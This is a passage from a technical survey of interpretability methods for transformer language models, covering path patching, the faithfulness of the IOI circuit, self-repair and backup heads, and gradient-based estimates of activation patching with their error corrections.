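Either result can be the larger one. If a feed-forward layer cancels most of what A wrote, the connection looks strong when we hold the layer fixed and weak when we recompute it. If A writes in directions that B doesn't read, and a feed-forward layer converts these into directions that B does read, the connection is absent when we hold the layer fixed and may be large when we recompute it. Holding the layers fixed shows whether B reads what A wrote, while recomputing them shows whether B depends on A through paths that don't include other heads.

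| Between heads A and B | What a connection means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward layers held fixed | B reads A's own output from the stream | Hanna and colleagues |
| Heads held fixed, feed-forward layers recomputed | B reads A's output, or what feed-forward layers make of it | Wang and colleagues |
| Everything recomputed | B responds to A by any route, including through other heads | Nguyen and colleagues |

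Hanna and colleagues treat each feed-forward layer as a component with its own connections. They can patch what feed-forward layer 10 sends to the logits while leaving the input to layer 11 unchanged, or also patch the path through feed-forward layer 11. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues freeze nothing between the two heads, and caution that the result doesn't establish direct communication.

Papers often use the same name for these different tests. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) states that it follows Wang and colleagues and recomputes the feed-forward layers. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) describes path patching as freezing the "non-targeted activations", a phrase that, taken literally, includes the feed-forward layers.

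The choice matters more when the two heads are further apart. An S-inhibition head in layer 7 and a name mover in layer 9 have two feed-forward layers between them. The signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives four routes. A duplicate-token head in layer 0 and an S-inhibition head in layer 7 have seven between them, which gives 128 routes. Wang and colleagues' method gives a single number for all the routes between two heads.

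Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method so that one can choose any set of routes. They rewrite the network so that every route from input to output has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers f_0 and f_1, for example, becomes

output = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test whether f_1 uses the output of f_0, one replaces only x_3 with another input. A route through a feed-forward layer is therefore separate from the route around it. The method treats the normalization before a head as part of that head, so it recomputes the divisor from the mixture of original and replaced inputs. The result thus includes A's effect on B through the divisor. This effect should usually be small with matched prompts, because A's output is likely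 to keep about the same length.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first applied this to induction in a two-layer attention-only model and, like the earlier Alignment Forum test, found the textbook account incomplete. The routes in that account scored 28.2%, where 0% means doing no better than replacing everything that passes through the induction heads. Adding routes for the current token and longer matches raised the score to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also raises the probability of some tokens just because they have appeared earlier, and adding the routes for this raised the score to 73.5%.

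One study examined how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Keeping the original number as input to only 8 of the 144 heads reproduced 98.0% of the effect, but every feed-forward layer was left in place.

### How well the IOI circuit reproduces the behaviour

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with their averages over sentences with three different names. They left the feed-forward layers running. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the original difference.

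A simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three blurrier heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the complete circuit. Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can offset leaving out heads that support it, so a close match doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets that left the logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

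The circuit did help predict an error. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause mistakes. When "Mary had a good day" was added between the two clauses, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead of "Mary", the figure was 0.4%.

The 87% figure does not come from a test of the connections in the diagram. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections but evaluated it by keeping whole heads. In such an evaluation, a name mover receives everything that the other heads in the circuit write, whether or not the diagram connects them. Miller and colleagues also point out that such scores are highly sensitive to details of the method.

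Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, later ran a stricter test that replaced the names on every route outside the circuit. With all feed-forward layers allowed on the circuit's routes, the logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the original. A second version kept only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. The logit difference then fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, even though this version let more of the model supply the inputs to the circuit's early heads.

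Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in both versions. But with 100 samples each, the standard error is about 0.21, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two versions. The difference suggests that feed-forward layers carry a substantial part of what passes between the heads in this circuit. Variengien attributes the gap between 50% and 87% to the stricter treatment of routes and to the use of other names, which does more damage than using averages. Variengien still considers the circuit one of the best small sets of routes for describing the behaviour, but concludes that many other routes matter too.

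### Circuit size

GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections if we count each head's queries, keys and values separately. Patching each one would take tens of thousands of runs for every pair of prompts, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. The size of the resulting circuit depends on how closely it must match the full model's behaviour. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, both with 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. The two models needed the same number of connections to reach 85% faithfulness. With fewer connections, the ordinary model's circuit performed better, but its faithfulness levelled off after 85–90%, so getting close to full faithfulness required a much larger circuit.

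The search method also matters. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. They looked for the heads and feed-forward layers that the model needs in its encoder, the part that reads the data, to write "sin". They used an evolutionary search that patched whole sets of components at once and favoured small sets, and it found a circuit of 57 components. "Sin" was among the model's top three choices for every test formula when everything outside the circuit was replaced by averages, and for none when the circuit was replaced instead.

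By contrast, a method they call direct logit attribution needed almost all the components to match the model's performance. Their method patches out each component separately, ranks the components by how much the logit changes, and adds them back in that order to a fully patched model. The model recomputes everything after each patch, so the ranking is based on total effects. Direct logit attribution usually means multiplying a component's output by the unembedding matrix, which their method never does. The result therefore compares ranking components one at a time with searching over sets, and doesn't show that direct effects are a poor guide to circuits.

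The ranking method also scores components by removing them from an intact model, but tests them by restoring them to a model in which every component is patched. If several components work together like the inputs to an AND neuron, each would score highly when removed, but restoring it would have no effect until the others were restored too. This could explain why adding back the first 50 components brought no improvement.

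## Why removing a head often changes less than its contribution predicts

Direct logit attribution may show that a head adds a lot to the right token's logit, yet the logit often falls only slightly when researchers remove the head. Rushing and Nanda call the gap self-repair:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total effect of ablating the head on the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to this logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the loss. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, more than the head contributed. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage, meaning that later components work worse without the head.

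Self-repair is defined by comparing two measurements, so it doesn't imply that the model detects damage and responds to it. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show two different ways of getting the same result. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit. In the first case, a later component always subtracts whatever the head adds, so the head has no net effect and the logit gets 0 with or without it. In the second, the head supplies the full 2, and a later component adds 2 only when the head is missing, so the logit gets 2 either way. Removing the head leaves the logit unchanged in both cases, so self-repair is 2 in each.

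### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They removed one attention or feed-forward layer at a time at the last position, replacing its output with the layer's output on each of 15 other prompts. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, calculated with the normalization scale frozen, with the change in that logit after removal.

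For most prompts and layers, removal had a smaller effect than the direct contribution. It was expected to have at least as large an effect, because it also deprives later layers of their input. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

"The Hydra Effect" measured the direct effect of every later layer again after each removal. When attention layer 18 was removed on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the model's top token, but they lowered it less after the removal of an attention layer that promoted that token.

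In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses (other attention layers taking over and feed-forward layers subtracting less) together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in later layers' direct effects. Nearly all of the compensation there came from the feed-forward layers.

"Interpretability in the Wild" suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might explain the backup heads it found in the IOI circuit. "The Hydra Effect" found self-repair in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. But that experiment removed whole layers, which is a drastic change, and it doesn't reveal which heads inside a layer compensate.

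### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on text from The Pile, using a million tokens for the Pythia models and smaller samples for larger models such as Llama-7B. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. In all the model families they tested, self-repair partly offset the loss of many heads in the later layers.

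The amount of repair varies widely around the averages. For the same head, the rest of the model might restore almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next. Head 14 of layer 20 in Pythia-410M had significant direct effects, but these hardly predicted how far the logit would fall when the head was removed. One therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming a fixed rate of repair.

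Part of the self-repair comes from rescaling by the final normalization. For each token, Rushing and Nanda divided this part by the head's direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30%, which they call directional, not precise. They summarize this figure as a share of self-repair, but they calculated a share of the direct effect. If self-repair restores 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

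Feed-forward neurons account for another part of the difference. Some of them subtract from a logit in response to what a head added, so removing the head also ends the subtraction. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and found that a few neurons accounted for much of it on any given token. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

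The neurons involved in repair differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, some adding to the repair and some reducing it, so the top few can contribute more than the total repair.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair is a by-product of how models build up an answer. Each layer may add to the residual stream what is still missing from the prediction. If an early head has already copied a name, later heads that could copy it would not, but they would if the early head were removed. To support this, they added three times the output of one head in GPT-2 medium to that head's input, and its direct effect fell. For other heads, however, the direct effect rose, and previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to be repaired.

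### Copy suppression and backup heads

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one source of self-repair in detail. Early components often predict that a word already in the text will come next, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". Head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the right word, "war", more likely.

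They checked both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When they used the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query, the best-matching key belonged to the same token 95.7% of the time. They then removed everything the head does except suppress words that have already appeared and that the model is predicting. The head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's output over general web text.

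This head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. It applies a general rule that lowers the model's loss overall, although on IOI sentences it seems to work against the right answer. The rule also produces self-repair. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head attends less to "Mary" and subtracts less from that name's logit. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later components.

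When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup name movers attend less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads subtract less and the backup heads copy more. The two types also respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues passed on the change in the name movers' output without the part that directly predicts "Mary", and most backup heads responded much as before. It remains unclear which signal these heads use.

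### Counterweights that are active before any damage

A copy-suppression head subtracts in the intact model and subtracts less when there is less to suppress, so it doesn't need to detect that anything is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always varies with its input. They therefore changed the input in steps.

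They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the right verdict. If a is a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner, they set it to

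a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ (a − a′)/2

The model is intact at a dose of λ = 1. At λ = 0 the core no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the activation from the partner statement. Standard ablations also correspond to doses, but the dose depends on the data. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average gave a dose near 0 for most pairs, but for some the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1.

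At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron or a single direction in a head's output, contributed to the right verdict. They swapped the unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there, and recorded how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They then fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a counterweight, a unit that contributes more as the core contributes less, and positive for a relay, a unit that follows the core. For one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the fit on true statements has an intercept of −1.78 and a slope of −1.16. Its contribution is −2.94 in the intact model (dose 1), −1.78 at dose 0 and −0.62 at dose −1. In an ablation at dose 0, the rise of 1.16 would be counted as repair, even though the neuron pushes against the correct verdict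 at all three doses.

Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole.

The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than a linear one. Straight lines fitted to the measurements at doses 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ reasonably well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better, and a curve did better still. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levelled off.

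Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling by the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked. They measured a difference between logits, which rescaling usually affects less than a single logit, so their result doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure for a single logit.

The experimenters also tested the theory on the IOI circuit by exchanging the outputs of two name movers between sentences with the names swapped. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled the copy-suppression head.

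Five of the seven heads are backup name movers, and calling these "counterweights" can mislead. A head that adds 0.1 to the right answer in the intact model and 0.3 after damage also has a negative slope, although it never opposes the answer. The result shows that these heads' response is graded, but not that they only appear to help because they stop opposing the answer, as happens in copy suppression. Heads that fit the same line can also work by different mechanisms, since one subtracts less and another copies more.

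Ahmad and colleagues say their account would be wrong if a component with almost no coupling to the core in the intact model became active only after ablation. They don't rule out such components outside the cases they tested.

### Searching for backups by removing the primary heads first

Such a component is the starting point of Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same zero effect when removed from the intact model. No score based on these measurements can tell them apart. Their method therefore removes a known set of primary heads first and scores each remaining head by

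score = (effect of removing the head after the primaries) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

The effect is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities. It counts any change in the output, so the method doesn't require the right answer. Subtracting the second term keeps a head that is equally important in both states from being counted as a backup.

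On IOI sentences, removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method, which compares the model before and after the removal, ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time. The best score computed on the intact model did so 66.5% of the time, and scores computed only after the removal reached 76.7%, so most of the improvement over the intact-model score comes from comparing the two states. Other heads still appear at the top of the ranking, partly because only 8 of the 141 candidates are known backups.

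The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths to the name movers whose removal did similar damage. Removing these instead of the name movers gave a success rate of only 40%, slightly below chance. Freezing the normalization raised the rate for the name movers to 98.3%, so rescaling doesn't explain why the backups are visible.

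The name movers were removed while the top eight heads were held at their outputs from the intact run, to test whether these selected heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when the known backups were held fixed instead, and by an average of 0.27, with wide variation, when eight random heads were held fixed.

The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The researchers also used the method to complete induction circuits in eight other models. The selected heads did better than random ones in all eight, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

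These results don't settle the dispute with Ahmad and colleagues. The known backups together already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they weren't dormant. Their response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, which fits a gradual response. A decisive test would weaken the name movers in small steps and track how heads with no measurable effect in the intact model respond. A flat response followed by a sudden rise would count against the counterweight account.

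### Where the repair comes from in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide self-repair into parts that add up exactly. They study heads that retrieve the right name on IOI sentences, and write the fall in the logit difference, H, as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads. R is the gain from copy-suppression heads subtracting less, B is the net gain from all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97. R accounted for 0.32 of this and B for 0.51, so reduced suppression (R) and backup (B) can both contribute to repair in the same model.

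They then compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order. They removed enough of each model's retrieval heads to take away about 0.8 of direct contribution, and measured the result on 2,000 new sentences. For the last column, they held the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their outputs from the intact run.

| Pythia model | Lost contribution (D) | Less suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Normalization (N) | Fall in logit difference (H) | Fall with responses held fixed |
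|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the three larger ones recovered between 32% and 46% of it. The source of the repair doesn't change smoothly with size. Reduced suppression accounted for most of the repair at 410M and none at 1B, where a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from backup heads. Each size has only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance variation in training.

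Backup heads in the larger models may have a sizeable effect even though the net repair is small. In the 12B model, holding both kinds of response fixed increased the fall in the logit difference from 0.58 to 1.02, which is more than the removed heads had contributed. That model has 34 main backup heads, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may cancel part of their effect. In the 1.4B model, holding the heads fixed also reduced the lost contribution to 0.71, so its entry in the last column isn't strictly comparable.

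The trend with size also appeared when the retrieval heads' weights were reduced to 4-bit precision. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% in the OPT model with 125 million parameters to 98% in the one with 6.7 billion. These figures come from one task and aren't directly comparable with the 70% repair in Chinchilla 7B, where McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers during factual recall.

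Gupta and colleagues also tested how backup heads work in Pythia by removing the retrieval heads' output only from what selected later heads read, leaving it in place for every other component. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less, as expected, but the backup heads hardly changed, so they seem to respond to wider consequences of the damage. Backup heads may get their signal differently in GPT-2 small, where Ahmad and colleagues found that later heads responded more strongly if their query weights were better matched to the name movers' output (a rank correlation of 0.82 over ten heads), which suggests a direct connection.

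### Whether the removed head was responsible

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The argument that it is irrelevant goes as follows:

1. In the intact run, the head adds a large amount to the right token's logit.
2. When we remove the head, the logit hardly falls.
3. A component is responsible for an output only if the output would have been different without it.
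4. Therefore the head is not responsible for the output.

The first premise can be true but misleading, because later components may already cancel the head's contribution in the intact model. The second premise depends on what replaces the head's output and on whether the measure is a single logit or a logit difference.

The third premise is a philosophical claim, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why it fails in some cases. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples, with the name movers playing Suzy's role.

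Another of Mueller's examples fits erasure better. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and so survives, but we wouldn't say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Similarly, a head can cause a later component to subtract the head's contribution, which keeps the logit where it was, without the final logit depending on the head. A head with a backup and a head whose output is erased can therefore have the same measured contribution and the same measured effect when removed, although only the first supplied the answer.

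One approach holds a head responsible only for its *contribution*, which is what it added in the actual run. It credits the name mover heads with producing "Mary" even if the backup heads could have replaced them. This suits someone who wants to explain a particular output. But it also credits heads whose output later components erase, and it gives no credit to heads that affect the output only through other heads.

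A second answer, which accepts the argument above, is that a head is responsible for a behaviour only if it is *necessary* for it. This standard suits someone deciding which heads a model can do without. Rushing and Nanda also point out that a circuit search only has to decide whether each head belongs in the circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will often leave them above the cut-off. But as an account of what happened, the standard has a problem: if the model would still answer "Mary" whichever single head was removed, then no head is responsible for an answer that the heads produced.

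McGrath and colleagues suggest using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality. In one version, something is a cause if changing it would change the outcome while certain other things are held at their actual values. The experiments that hold backup heads at their intact outputs apply this idea. They confirm that the name movers mattered, because removing them makes the answer worse when the backups can't compensate. However, holding every later component fixed just gives the direct effect, which includes contributions that are later erased. The experimenter still has to choose which components to hold, and choosing sensibly requires knowing how the repair works.

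A third answer assigns responsibility to sets of heads. Gong and colleagues report that removing the name movers together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the set is important even if no single head in it is. This answer is the most useful for someone who wants to disable a behaviour, but it gives the backups as much credit as the name movers, which contributed more in the intact run.

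Finding the right set is also hard. Mueller notes that nobody can test all combinations, and recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. Backups are easier to find than other redundant components because one can remove the known heads and look for new effects. If several heads are active at once and any one of them is enough, like the two heads feeding an OR neuron, the search has no obvious starting point. Mueller says nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of redundancy in a large language model.

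The sets of heads can also be too large to be informative. In Wang's study of groups of connected heads, fixing the five strongest induction heads at their average outputs removed only 3.6% of GPT-2 large's ability to copy repeated sequences. In Pythia-2.8B, fixing a whole group of 443 heads, 43% of the model's total, removed 97.1%. A random set with the same number of heads in each layer, about half of them from the group, removed 90.5%. Much of the group was therefore unnecessary, and the result does little to identify the heads that did the copying.

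## Gradient estimates of patching, and where they go wrong

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. This is often practical for whole attention heads. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads, so testing them all on one prompt takes 1,024 runs. The number grows quickly if we treat each token position separately or also test neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, where a node is one neuron at one position. Patching every node and averaging over 100 pairs of prompts would take 270 billion runs.

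*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once from gradients. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, a + δ its activation on the matched prompt, and M the output measure, such as a logit difference. Patching the component changes the output by

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces M with a straight line that has the same slope at a, so M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ. This gives the estimate

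Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and δ for every component. One backward pass from M on the original prompt then gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough however many components there are. Kramár and colleagues credit the method to a 2022 post by Neel Nanda.

The gradient adds up all the paths from a component to the output, so the estimate includes indirect effects, which direct logit attribution leaves out. But the estimate treats every later softmax, feed-forward layer and normalization as linear, which is why it gave twice the true effect of removing a head's input to the AND neuron with a bias of −1.5.

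Researchers often use the estimates as a filter, running exact patching only on the highest-ranked components. If an estimate is too high, they waste one run, but if it is too low, they may never test the component, which is a more serious error.

### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two ways in which attribution patching misses important components.

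One source of error is saturation in the attention softmax. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, and its score for "Mary" is 5 higher than its score for the other. The softmax gives "Mary" a weight of 0.993. If patching a key changes the difference in scores from 5 to −1, the weight falls to 0.269, a drop of 0.724. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.0066, so the gradient estimate of the drop is only 6 × 0.0066 = 0.04, about eighteen times too small.

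The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In a test where Pythia-12B named the country a city belongs to, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in finding the attention components that plain attribution patching had ranked too low.

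Gradient estimates can also go wrong when large effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the logit difference and later components subtract 1.9 in response, so the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the subtraction by 5%, the estimated total is 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. Erasure, as in GELU-4L, produces this kind of cancellation.

To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues run one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. When they block the layer that does the subtracting, the head's direct contribution of 2 reappears. They average the absolute values of these estimates. This procedure, called GradDrop, needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. However, a head whose effects really do cancel can also get a high score, which is acceptable in a filter but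 not in a measurement of the total effect.

There is less evidence for cancellation than for saturation. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose ranking GradDrop improved most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have occurred between indirect paths.

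AtP* is attribution patching with both fixes. Its developers recommend it for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt and averaging already reduces the problem.

A further check looks for components that the method may still have missed. It patches random subsets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%, and compares the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test turns these differences into an upper limit on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024. The comparison is unbiased only if the components' effects are additive. With pairwise interactions, the bias equals the inclusion probability times the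 sum of the component's interactions with all the others, so the probability has to be small.

Attribution patching followed by exact tests found the most important components with less compute than any non-gradient method in the comparison, and AtP* missed fewer of them. It worked only somewhat worse on two unrelated pieces of text than on carefully matched prompts. On IOI sentences, however, AtP* did notably worse when the exact test restored activations instead of corrupting them, and Kramár and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain why.

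These results concern how the components rank, not how close each estimate is to the true effect. The estimates are also compared with exact patching of one component at a time, so even a perfect estimate would give a head a low score if other components largely compensate when it is patched.

### Connections and integrated gradients

*Edge attribution patching* applies the same idea to connections. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the score of the connection from component i to component j as

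I_ij = (a_i − ã_i) · ∂z/∂h_j

where a_i and ã_i are the outputs of component i on the original and the matched prompt, h_j is the input to component j, and z is the output measure. The difference runs from the matched prompt to the original, so a positive score means that the connection supports the original answer. The score estimates the effect of patching one connection while holding all components in between fixed, as Hanna and colleagues did for the greater-than circuit. It took 1.6 seconds to estimate all the connections in GPT-2 small on 100 examples in a test by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*.

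Kramár and colleagues see less need for GradDrop when estimating the effects of connections between components, because if a head's direct contribution and a later component's response cancel, they appear as separate connections with opposite signs. Saturation is still a problem, because the receiving component may be a query, a key or a neuron.

*Integrated gradients* reduces the error from saturation by averaging the gradient between the two activations, as in the earlier example of the AND and OR neurons. In the softmax example, the slopes at score differences of 4, 2 and 0 are 0.018, 0.105 and 0.25. Their average is 0.124, which gives a predicted drop of 0.75, close to the true drop of 0.724.

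We can move one head along this path while everything else stays at its original value, or move all components together. Moving one head gives its exact patching effect if the steps are small enough, but it takes one backward pass per step for each head. For Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching each head exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes, so moving heads one at a time is mainly useful as a benchmark for other estimates.

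Moving all components together, as in EAP-IG, needs only one forward and one backward pass per step. But the scores then include interactions between components, as in the OR neuron, where each head got half the credit although removing either one alone has no effect. The circuits that EAP-IG finds can also vary with the prompts and settings.

### The second-order error

Zhang and Wang wrote out the error of attribution patching by taking the Taylor expansion one term further:

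Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation. It describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. The remainder Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the Hessian itself changes between the two activations. Adding the quadratic term to the estimate gives the corrected version:

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ

The full Hessian would be far too large to compute, but the correction needs only the product Hδ, which comes from taking the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, the correction made the calculation 2.8 times slower.

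In the softmax example, the second derivative at the starting point is about −0.0066, so the correction is ½ × 36 × (−0.0066) = −0.118. This moves the estimated change in attention weight from −0.040 to −0.158, but the true change is −0.724. The correction helps only a little because the curvature at the starting point is about as small as the slope.

The multi-step version divides δ into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and a new correction at the start of each:

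Δ̂_K = Σ_k [∇M(a_k) · δ/K + δᵀH(a_k)δ/(2K²)], with a_k = a + kδ/K and k running from 0 to K − 1

The error bound falls in proportion to 1/K². With three steps, the estimate in the example is −0.773, within 7% of the true value.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

In the example, R is about 3, a clear warning that the gradient estimate may be wrong. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates with R above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

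They recommend running attribution patching on every component, computing this score, and correcting only the components with high scores. By their figures, this gives 97% of the benefit of full correction with 28% of the computation. But computing the score already gives the one-step correction, since both need the same term δᵀHδ. The score can therefore save work only by showing which components need the multi-step correction.

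The table gives the paper's main results for attention heads. Each figure is the average error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct token.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
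| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run | 71.4% |

GIM, in the last column, is Edin and colleagues' method.

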